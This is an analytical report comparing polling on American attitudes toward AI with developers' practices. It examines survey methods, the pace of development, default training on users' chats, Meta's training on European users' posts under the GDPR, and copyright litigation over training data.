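# When AI Companies Act Against Public Opinion: Data Use, Autonomy, Release Speed and What Follows

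## Public attitudes, developer practice and how a gap between them is measured

Since 2023, about half of American adults have told pollsters they are more concerned than excited about the spread of artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71% expected its growing use to make their personal information less secure. Meanwhile, AI companies have continued to train models on people's data, give those models more to do unsupervised, and release new ones at short intervals. When opinion and practice differ in this way, sometimes people protest or sue, sometimes lawmakers intervene, and sometimes little happens. Earlier disputes over genetically modified food, research on human tissue and health records, and animal experiments include examples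 of each outcome.

This report is mainly about *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta and SpaceXAI also train large models, as do several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Most people know these firms, if at all, through their chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the report on Pew's February survey, found that 44% of adults use OpenAI's ChatGPT and 24% use Google's Gemini, while only 6% use Anthropic's Claude. A company can therefore be a technical leader even though few survey respondents have used its product.

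### Terms

A *gap* is a difference between what most people say they want done with a technology and what its developers do. To show a gap, a researcher needs a survey question about a specific practice and a record of that practice. Much polling on AI provides neither. If people say they are more concerned than excited about AI, for example, a developer who wanted to comply would not know which practice to change.

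A *stated preference* is what a person tells a survey they want, and a *revealed preference* is what their choices, such as using a product, suggest they want. On AI the two often differ. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Choices may be better evidence than survey answers, which take little effort to give, but they are weak evidence of what people want unless those people could have chosen otherwise. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which summarizes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, reports that 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI. Other people go along with a practice they dislike because resisting seems useless, which is called *resignation*. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Associated Press reporters interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving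 too fast* (2026), fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

The *opinion margin* is the percentage of respondents who object to a practice minus the percentage who accept it. If 60% object and 30% accept, the margin is 30 percentage points. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote or buy products.

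Three outcomes are possible once a gap exists, and each has its own observable sign:

- *Backlash* is organised or mass action against a developer or a technology. An observer can count it, in people at a protest, accounts that users cancel in a boycott, complaints that lawyers file, or votes.
- *Regulation* means binding rules, made by a legislature, agency or court, that change what developers may do. The sign is a dated legal text together with a practice that differs before and after it. Promises do not qualify. In autumn 2026 President Donald Trump said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a reprint of an ABC News story. That document is not regulation, however faithfully the companies keep to it.
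- *Quiet acceptance* means that the disputed practice continues, with neither backlash nor binding rules that change it. Its sign is an absence, so any finding of quiet acceptance is provisional. A quiet year may simply be the year before the lawsuit.

The outcomes can follow one another. A lawsuit is backlash, and the judgment that ends it may be regulation.

### The American baseline

The longest regular series on the subject comes from Pew. The topline (the table of raw results) for its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults gives, in percentages, every result since 2021 for a question about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel (Pew Research Center, 2026).

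| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise happened in one 14-point step between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Since then concern has stayed between 50% and 52%, a range that sampling error alone could produce, so these polls don't show a steady rise in alarm. A change of wording did not cause the jump. Pew's 2021 question opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but concern moved by only one point between that version and the next.

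Opinion can shift within groups even when the overall figure stays steady. Rutgers found that in August 2026, 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, about the same as in late 2024. Over the same period, the share fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

Gallup and Bentley University ask a different question from Pew's and find a different trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of adults believed AI does more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew's series has no such dip in 2025. In the 2026 Gallup survey, 52% answered that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% that it does more good. Opinion worsened most among people aged 18 to 29, of whom 27% saw more harm than good in 2024 and 47% in 2026. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in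 a year, compared with a drop from 31% to 27% among all adults. Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain these changes, since the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it rose from 64% to 70% over two years.

Two good survey series give different results, so it helps to look at more surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data, all based on random samples. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. Pew found 52% negative and 9% positive, and Gallup found 39% and 9%. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. In Ipsos's October 2026 survey for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it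 good. The fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, also found more negative views than positive ones.

Roser notes that many people take a middle answer when they can, and that fewer then report a positive view. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and both got 9% on the positive side. Where respondents had to choose a side, the positive share was about four times as large, while the negative share was only a little above Pew's. It seems that many people who choose the middle answer are mild optimists, or at least lean that way when pressed. Pew's ratio of more than five negative answers to one positive therefore fairly describes people with a definite feeling, but not the country as a whole.

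Public opinion of AI is more favourable abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, draws on an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. In that poll, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said such products made them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous, while people in North America and much of Europe were less excited and more nervous. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the poll. The average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%. These figures are more than a year old, and respondents to international online polls can differ from the general population. Stanford HAI warns that in another such survey the Nigerian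 respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall.

### How a survey answer comes about

Pollsters decide whom to ask and which answers respondents can choose from. A pollster draws a *probability sample* at random from the whole population. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, describes this process for its own panel. NORC selects households at random from a national frame that covers about 97% of them, so that each household in the frame has a known chance of selection, and then recruits by mail, email, telephone and home visits. The frame misses some people, such as those whose only address is a post office box.

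Anyone can join an opt-in panel. Its organisers can weight the answers to match the census on age, education or region, but they cannot correct for traits they never measured, including whatever made a person sign up. Roser, who excluded such polls, cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed.

Pollsters treat doubt differently. On the pace of AI, Pew Research Center (2026) shows "not sure" as an answer online and instructs telephone interviewers to read it aloud. In the notes to its October survey, Ipsos (2026) distinguishes people who skip a question from those who select "no opinion", which telephone respondents had to volunteer. It cautions that a change since an older telephone poll may come from the change of method. The number of unsure respondents can be large on policy questions. When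 the Civic Health and Institutions Project asked Americans in 2025 whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, 27% chose too far, 41% chose not far enough and, according to Stanford HAI, more than a third chose "not sure".

Trade-off questions are more informative than simple ones, provided the trade-off is fair. AP-NORC let respondents rate each government priority separately, so they could call everything important. About eight in ten gave a high rating to keeping AI under human control, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Fox News made registered voters choose, and eight in ten preferred careful development to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Ipsos and Google asked an international sample to choose between two other priorities. Fostering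 advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation was more important to 58%, and protecting affected industries through regulation was more important to 41%.

Someone in favour of a slowdown could cite the Fox survey, and someone against it could cite Google's. But in each survey, the more popular answer was linked to an attractive purpose. Fox linked caution to managing risk, and Google linked innovation to medicine. Google is also a frontier developer with an interest in the result. It could get a favourable result without distorting any answers, because much depends on the alternative a question offers.

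How a question names AI can also affect the answers. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% said good while 40% said bad. That is much more favorable than the Ipsos result on AI and society. Naming a familiar product may have helped, but the surveys were ten months apart and opinion was changing. When Napolitan asked the same question five months before its December survey, 48% said good and 28% said bad.

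Survey respondents also have different ideas of what "AI" is. When Pew asked for the first type that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and which frontier developers now put at the centre of their business. Answers also depend on where AI is used. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more Americans expect harm than good from AI in their daily lives and in education, but that they are divided about health care.

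The Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. That comparison is approximate because an earlier, eight-statement version of the test from the Rutgers RAD Collaboratory let people answer "not sure", which lowers a score without any guessing. Of all respondents, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among daily users, 82% said so, but they scored only 49% on the test. The sample was not random (a market research firm filled quotas for age, race and other traits), so the exact figures are uncertain, but flaws in the sampling are unlikely to explain why daily users were much more confident than respondents overall when their scores were almost the same.

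Developers have some reason to discount the opinions of people who know little about AI when a question depends on technical knowledge. To say whether AI is advancing too quickly, people have to judge how fast it is advancing and what will follow, and those who know little may judge badly or take their answer from the last headline they saw. Other questions need hardly any technical knowledge. People can decide that they want to know when an employer uses AI to evaluate them without understanding how the system works. Among the Rutgers respondents, 76% wanted employers to disclose this, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

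### Two polls on the pace of AI

Survey questions about the pace of AI development show how much these details matter. Pew asked about it in February 2026, YouGov (2026) in late May and early June, and AP-NORC in late September. YouGov used an opt-in panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults. The last column of the table counts "too fast" as opposition to the present pace and combines the other two opinions as acceptance, on the reasoning that someone who wants AI to develop faster does not object to the present pace.

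| Survey | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Remainder (%) | Opinion margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 | 42 |
| YouGov, May–June | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 42 |
| AP-NORC figures in Fortune, September | 64 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 29 |

A newspaper could run the same headline over all three. Yet the margin is 42 points in Pew's survey and 29 in AP-NORC's.

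The Pew and AP-NORC margins differ by 13 points, with an error of about 6, so sampling error does not account for the difference. A margin is less certain than a single percentage because it combines two shares that both vary from sample to sample. If *p* is the share against and *q* the share who accept, both written as fractions, the error on the margin is the survey's published error multiplied by 2√(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²). This raises Pew's error from 1.6 points to about 2.6, and AP-NORC's from 2.9 to about 5.5.

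The remainder column is more suggestive. Pew offered a "not sure" option, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three opinions add up to 99%, as one would expect from a question without that option. Pew's margin would have been 58 points if all its unsure respondents had objected to the pace, and 26 if all had accepted it. AP-NORC's margin of 29 is close to the bottom of that range, as if nearly everyone without a firm opinion had declined to object when made to choose. People in the middle similarly lean towards the positive side when pollsters remove the middle answer.

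That explanation is plausible but unproven. The surveys were seven months apart. Labow also describes AP-NORC's result as a view of AI technology in the United States, whereas Pew asked about AI in general, and a respondent thinking of China might well believe that AI is advancing quickly while the United States moves slowly. To settle this, a pollster would have to give the two versions to random halves of one sample in the same week.

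The party figures differ as well. YouGov found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying "too quickly"; AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. The parties nearly agree in the first poll and are 22 points apart in the second, although the polls' totals differ by only one point. All three polls show that many more Americans object to the pace than accept it. They do not support fine comparisons, such as a claim that the public minds the speed of AI ten points more than some other practice, unless the same pollster asked both questions in the same form.

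### What a margin leaves out

A margin counts mild and strong opinions equally. WOND Radio reported that in the October Ipsos survey, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, a margin of minus one (bad minus good). But 15% called AI extremely bad for them, and only 3% called it extremely good. For AI's effect on society, those figures were 17% and 2%. Strong feelings make people more likely to join a protest or a lawsuit, so the 15% is more useful for predicting backlash than the margin is.

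Measures of the gap also leave out salience, or how important people consider an issue. On the day of the midterm elections in November 2026, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining voters were divided among all other issues, including AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) likewise cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. The same article mentions another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Fortune noted before the vote that data centres had become prominent in major races. AI may matter little to voters as a general issue but a good deal when it involves a data centre near their homes.

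The polls also leave unclear what people would give up for a slower industry. Pew's question on pace did not include a trade-off, such as a later medical treatment or a more expensive subscription. The Fox question did include one, falling behind China, and most voters still chose caution, but answering did not require them to give anything up. Behaviour gives a firmer indication, and Pew's February survey covers some. Of the 51% of adults who do not use chatbots, 54% said that concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason. This means more than a quarter of all adults go without a popular product at least partly because of what its makers might do with their data. It is unclear how much of a sacrifice this is, since 60% of non-users also gave a lack of interest as a major reason.

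## Training models on people's conversations, posts and published work

In a Pew survey, 71% of Americans said they expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In other surveys, pollsters ask the narrower question of whether developers may train models on chats, social media posts and books that people wrote for another purpose. The companies publish terms describing what they do with such material, which allows a fairly direct comparison between what people say they want and what the companies do.

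### How a chat or a post becomes training data

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and ratings to make the model answer usefully and refuse dangerous requests. Developers normally use public posts in pre-training. Chats are especially useful in post-training because they show what people ask for and where the model's answers fell short. Developers rarely disclose which chats they used at which stage.

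When someone uses a chatbot, the company stores the message and the reply, often along with uploaded files, voice recordings and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. An account setting determines whether the company may train on the chat. The setting either requires the user's agreement first (*opt-in*) or allows training until the user refuses (*opt-out*). Anthropic keeps chats it may train on for up to five years, and Google keeps them for 18 months unless the user picks another period.

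Companies may filter text before training on it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* commits the company to separating each chat from the user's account details and to filtering or obscuring sensitive data. Microsoft promises to remove names, phone numbers and addresses, and to blur faces in images. Such filters catch these identifiers more easily than personal details revealed in a story. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) points out that a chat about an illness may also disclose how the person caught it. It cites reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta and identified at least one user from the transcripts.

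A chat is difficult to remove after training because the model has no separate copy of it. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and training on a text changes many of them very slightly. The changes from one chat mix with the changes from everything else. To remove the chat completely, the developer would have to train the model again without it, at roughly the original cost.

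The companies' promises therefore cover only future use of the data. A Claude user who deletes a chat or turns off the training setting keeps the data out of later training, but the data remain in finished models and in training runs already under way, as Anthropic explains in *How long do you store my data?* Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), staff disconnect chats from the user's account before outside reviewers read them. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means the user cannot delete the reviewed chats, which Google keeps for up to three years.

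Anthropic tells users that models "do not store text like a database". That is accurate, but a model can still reproduce some of what it learned. *AI hot mess*, an article by Pesch, a German professor of data protection law, cites studies in which researchers extracted nearly word-for-word passages and personal contact details from several companies' models. Claude was among the models tested. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission made three companies delete personal information and the algorithms trained on it. None of the three was a large developer of language models.

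### Default settings at six developers

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded each one against categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. They found that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The written policies firmly support this for five companies, but it is only probable for Amazon, whose policies did not mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot stating that the company may review and retain chats to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

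The table below updates the review where later terms are available. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon date from 2025 and may have changed.

| Company and chatbot | Training on adult consumers' chats | How a user can refuse | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | On by default, including for paying individuals | Account setting or privacy portal | August 2026 |
| Google, Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off Keep Activity, or use temporary chats | July 2026 |
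| Anthropic, Claude | Yes, if the training setting is on | Account setting or incognito chats | August 2026 |
| Meta, Meta AI | Yes, unless the user objects | Objection form | September 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | On by default | Account setting | May 2025 |
| Amazon, Nova | Probably | None specified | May 2025 |

The OpenAI entry combines two OpenAI pages, *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *What if I want to keep my history on*. The second, a help page, confirms that data sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. For Gemini, Google (2025) stated that the activity setting was on by default for users aged 18 or older. The 2026 notice describes what the setting does and how to turn it off. But Google uses audio and video from live conversations to improve its services only if the user turns that on.

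Business customers get better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on chats from their business products by default, and OpenAI asks those customers to opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system. The business terms also suggest that opt-in is workable when customers insist on it. A company with confidential documents can refuse to sign a contract, while a person with a free account has little bargaining power.

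The review reports that four of the six companies appear to train on minors' chats, but the evidence varies. Google did so for users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. The researchers inferred that OpenAI and Meta did so because both companies allowed teenage accounts and described no separate treatment for them. OpenAI has since given parents control of the training setting on linked teenage accounts. The evidence on Amazon is again doubtful, because the review's text lists it as accepting users from 13 and the table lists it as refusing them. Microsoft excluded signed-in minors from training, and Anthropic did not allow minors to use its service.

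### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they had opted in, with exceptions such as chats flagged for safety review. At the end of August, it announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), under which users of the Free, Pro and Max plans could let the company train on their chats and coding sessions. New users would choose during sign-up, and existing users would see a pop-up window with the training toggle already switched on.

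Everyone on those plans had until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, to make a selection. After the deadline, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Users who left the toggle on agreed to let Anthropic keep their data for five years, and the existing 30-day limit still applied to those who switched it off. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats.

Anthropic presented this as "giving users the choice". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right. Every existing user saw a screen about training, which is more than most companies have arranged. But people who clicked through without reading, as people usually do, agreed to let their chats be used for training,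 when under the earlier terms those chats would have been left out.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* told users that the company's commitments had not changed, including that users "can control whether your conversations are used" to improve its models. Users had that control both before and after 2025, but the default changed, which is likely to matter more for most people. The default also makes the toggle a poor measure of what users want. If only a small share switched it off, some of the rest would have been content and others would never have noticed it.

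### Meta and Europeans' public posts

Meta's case involves posts, photos and comments on Facebook and Instagram, some of them many years old, and it took place under stricter law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Under legitimate interest, a company can use the data without asking if it needs them for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. This assessment includes what those people could reasonably expect.

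In June 2024 Meta emailed European users about a new privacy policy that would allow it to use their content for AI from 26 June. The policy gave users a right to object, but Pesch writes that the objection form was so hard to find that media outlets published step-by-step guides to it. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and the Irish data protection authority (Meta's main regulator in the EU) asked for a delay. Meta agreed, and also narrowed the plan to adults' public content. In April 2025 it announced that training would start on 27 May.

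A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta's planned training. The night before the hearing, the Irish authority announced that Meta could go ahead if it put certain safeguards in place. At the hearing, the Hamburg regulator expressed serious doubts about the plan and said he would start an urgent procedure against it. The court refused the order on 23 May. Meta began training on 27 May as planned, and Hamburg dropped its procedure the same day.

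Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's approving account, sets out the court's reasons. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing generative AI and needed large amounts of European data for models suited to European languages and cultures. They found that users' rights did not outweigh this, since Meta used only public content, removed details such as phone numbers, gave six weeks' notice and offered an objection form that an average user could manage. They reasoned that people who publicly post sensitive facts, such as those about health or religion, have made them public. The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from combining a person's data across their services. The court held that Meta would not breach this rule by putting text from Facebook and Instagram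 into one unsorted collection without matching up individual users.

Pesch disputes both the reasoning and the procedure. She says the court relied on an informal statement from a Meta product director and a one-page press release that cited no provision of the GDPR. Some of her account comes from two people who attended the hearing, one of whom was involved on the plaintiff's side. Regardless of what they reported, the judges applied the lighter standard of an emergency proceeding and so did not finally settle whether the training was lawful, as Freshfields also acknowledges.

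noyb then tried to measure what users wanted. It commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and noyb (2025) published the results in August. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, and 27% had not heard of the plan. About 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered Meta informing them at all.

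noyb was in a legal dispute with Meta and considering a class action, so it had an interest in the result. It also stretched the figures. It claimed that 68.5 million Europeans never learned of the change, by applying the German result to at least 274 million users across the EU, and its arithmetic is off as well, since 27% of 274 million is 74 million. Still, it would take a very large bias to turn a majority in favour into 7%.

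The survey is less decisive as a legal argument than noyb suggested. The GDPR test is what users could reasonably expect, and people can expect something they dislike. By noyb's count, 73% had heard of Meta's plans. The figures for recalled notices raise more doubt about the Cologne court's assumption that notice and an easy objection form protected users. Some people will have seen a notice and forgotten it, but an objection form does little to protect those who don't know about the plans.

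Two later rulings had different outcomes. On 19 June 2025 an Amsterdam court barred Meta from using one man's data until his main case was decided. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* reports that the judges took no position on the Digital Markets Act and acted mainly because the use would be irreversible. In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a Dutch foundation's request to stop the training altogether, because the foundation had waited too long after the April announcement. According to PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections*, the court accepted that Meta's training inevitably takes in children's data when adults post about their children.

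Because data is difficult to remove from a trained model, the Amsterdam court protected a user who had clearly objected. For everyone else, the same difficulty meant that once Meta had started training, a later court victory could at best stop further use. The objectors made their main gains before any court ruled, when Meta, under pressure from regulators, delayed training by a year, narrowed its plan and improved its objection form. Pesch grants that this left Meta's users with more say than its rivals' users had. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that xAI was training its Grok model on their tweets.

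### What users object to

In a June 2026 DuckDuckGo survey of 1,944 American adults, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations unless the user opts out. Only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats. Asked how they felt about companies training AI on their conversations, 58% were uncomfortable and 30% were very uncomfortable. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and promotes its own rival chat service in the article reporting the results. The respondents came from an online panel and the company did not weight the answers, so the figures are rough. People can also be uneasy about a practice and still accept it in return for a free product, so the discomfort figures do not measure opposition.

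In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment that helps identify which features of a data practice people mind. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, for a total of 9,000 judgments. In every scenario, someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the country, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user knew or had agreed, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether identifying information had been removed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

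Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information affected how appropriate people found the sharing. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. People rated sharing with a large technology company about as appropriate as sharing with a hospital, and training future AI models about as appropriate a purpose as fighting terrorism or studying AI's risks to society.

The safeguards had only small effects, though. Sharing data without informing the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points out of 100 compared with asking first. Leaving in identifying information lowered it by 2 points, and not anonymizing the conversations lowered it by a little over 1. For a hospital in the United States, the model the researchers fitted to the answers predicts a rating of 41 with every protection in place, still below the neutral point of 50, and about 34 with none.

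Participants rated scenarios in which they were only informed of the collection almost the same as scenarios in which they were asked for consent. Their ratings were measurably lower when nobody told them. This is evidence against undisclosed collection, but it gives less support to the claim that users insist on opt-in. An opt-out with a notice that people saw might have done about as well, although the researchers did not test one.

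People reading 30 nearly identical paragraphs may have stopped noticing who received the data. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large difference between recipients in this format, but someone facing a real request from a hospital or an advertiser might react more strongly. The sample also had higher shares of men, Democrats and college graduates than the country as a whole.

Answers to other questions in the same study were more favourable to developers. Asked whether they would give chatbots access to their chat history in exchange for more personalised answers, participants averaged 63 on the 100-point scale, on the willing side, compared with 17 for access to their email. So people do not reject every use of their conversations, and they seem more open to one that benefits them directly, whereas training a general model spreads the benefit across all users and the company.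 Participants also confided in ChatGPT despite their wariness. Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. A later section discusses why people keep using services whose data practices they dislike.

### Published work

Copyright gives authors, artists and publishers a legal right that chatbot users do not have. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, an opinion margin of 86 points. Of 76 practitioners (AI academics and industry professionals), 64% were against and 31% in favour, a margin of 33 points.

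The researchers recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people answer each other's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe. Such a sample cannot show that 90% of any country's population objects, and the question did not mention drawbacks such as weaker models. The comparison between the two groups is more informative, because Loakman and Lin recruited both in similar ways. Even among people who work on AI, objectors outnumbered supporters by two to one. However, the practitioners included many academics, so their answers are weak evidence of what the people who decide what a frontier developer trains on think. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners know how slow and expensive licensing is and stand to gain from easier access to data.

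The British government asked a similar question in a consultation that opened in December 2024. It proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out by reserving their rights. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses. According to the government's progress statement of December 2025, 88% of those who used the online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the opt-out, the government's preferred option. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the creative industries had campaigned hard, so the 88% is better evidence of how much the issue mattered to creators than of national opinion. The objectors still blocked the opt-out. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option and left the existing law in place, without the licensing rule the objectors wanted.

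In the United States, the dispute has gone to court, mostly over whether training counts as *fair use*, which permits some copying without permission. The Rio Times surveyed the cases in November 2026 and described a split. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he warned that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is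 fair use remains unsettled. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The payment was for how Anthropic had obtained the books, and the settlement did not stop the training itself, which some writers object to. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer may buy a printed book, scan it and train on it without asking the author. Loakman and Lin count Anthropic's purchase and destructive scanning of printed books among the loopholes that companies have exploited.

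Challenging how developers obtained their material remains a promising approach for copyright holders. Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge let a film studio proceed with a suit accusing Meta of downloading its films to train models. But copyright holders first have to learn what a developer used. In another case that September, the judge thought it unlikely that Meta had used only the nine magazine issues it had disclosed from a 17-year period, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

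EU copyright law already allows the automated analysis of works, known as text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. A Hungarian publisher's case against Google raises the question of whether this exception covers the training of language models. In November 2026 Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, argued in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training involves copying protected works, but that the copying neither conflicts with the works' normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms their owners' interests. He also considered the question hypothetical, because nothing indicated that Google had trained on this publisher's articles. Such opinions do not bind the court, which may decide the case without ruling on training.

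### The developers' reasons

Developers emphasise the control they give users. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep the chat history, and both OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats that they exclude from training. But opting out can mean losing other features. A Gemini user who turns off Keep Activity loses the saved history and the connection to Google Workspace, and cannot use Gemini Spark, which carries out tasks in a remote browser. OpenAI's separate settings suggest that a developer can at least offer saved history without training on it.

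The wording of the terms can also make a default look like the user's decision. In March 2026, a passage in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) included the words "when you share your content with us". By August, the same passage began "When you allow your content to be used to train our models". OpenAI still trained on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, so "allow" covered users who had done nothing.

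A stronger argument is that real conversations are valuable and hard to replace, because testers cannot anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask. Anthropic argues that users' chats make its systems better at detecting scams and abuse and less likely to flag harmless conversations. OpenAI also cites gains in capability and safety. Asking users to opt in would probably yield far fewer chats, and the volunteers would probably differ from other users. Medical researchers have raised the same objection to asking patients for consent to use their records. A model trained on volunteers' chats might work least well for the people who are most cautious about their data.

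The safety argument is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic may already analyse chats that its systems flag and use them to train the models its safety team relies on, even when the user has refused training. The default setting mainly adds ordinary conversations, which Anthropic hopes will also improve coding, analysis and reasoning. Those improvements would benefit users, but also Anthropic commercially. Anthropic competed for more than two years without training on consumers' chats by default. This shows that a frontier developer can compete without doing so, but it doesn't show what Anthropic gave up.

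The developers' best argument about published work is cost. A pre-training collection contains text by millions of people, many of whom no company could trace, and paying the Anthropic settlement's per-book rate for every web page would be ruinous. Loakman and Lin add that a country requiring permission for everything could put its developers at a disadvantage to those in countries with looser rules. Freshfields similarly argues that a blanket ban on using personal data would make training in Europe virtually impossible.

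These are good reasons not to demand individual consent for every sentence on the web. They apply less to large publishers and platforms, which developers can find and pay. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all say they license some of their data, and Google has reportedly licensed posts from Reddit. These reasons hardly apply to chatbot users, whom a company can ask in the chatbot itself at almost no expense. The risk for the company is that many of them will refuse.

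## How much AI systems may decide and do on their own

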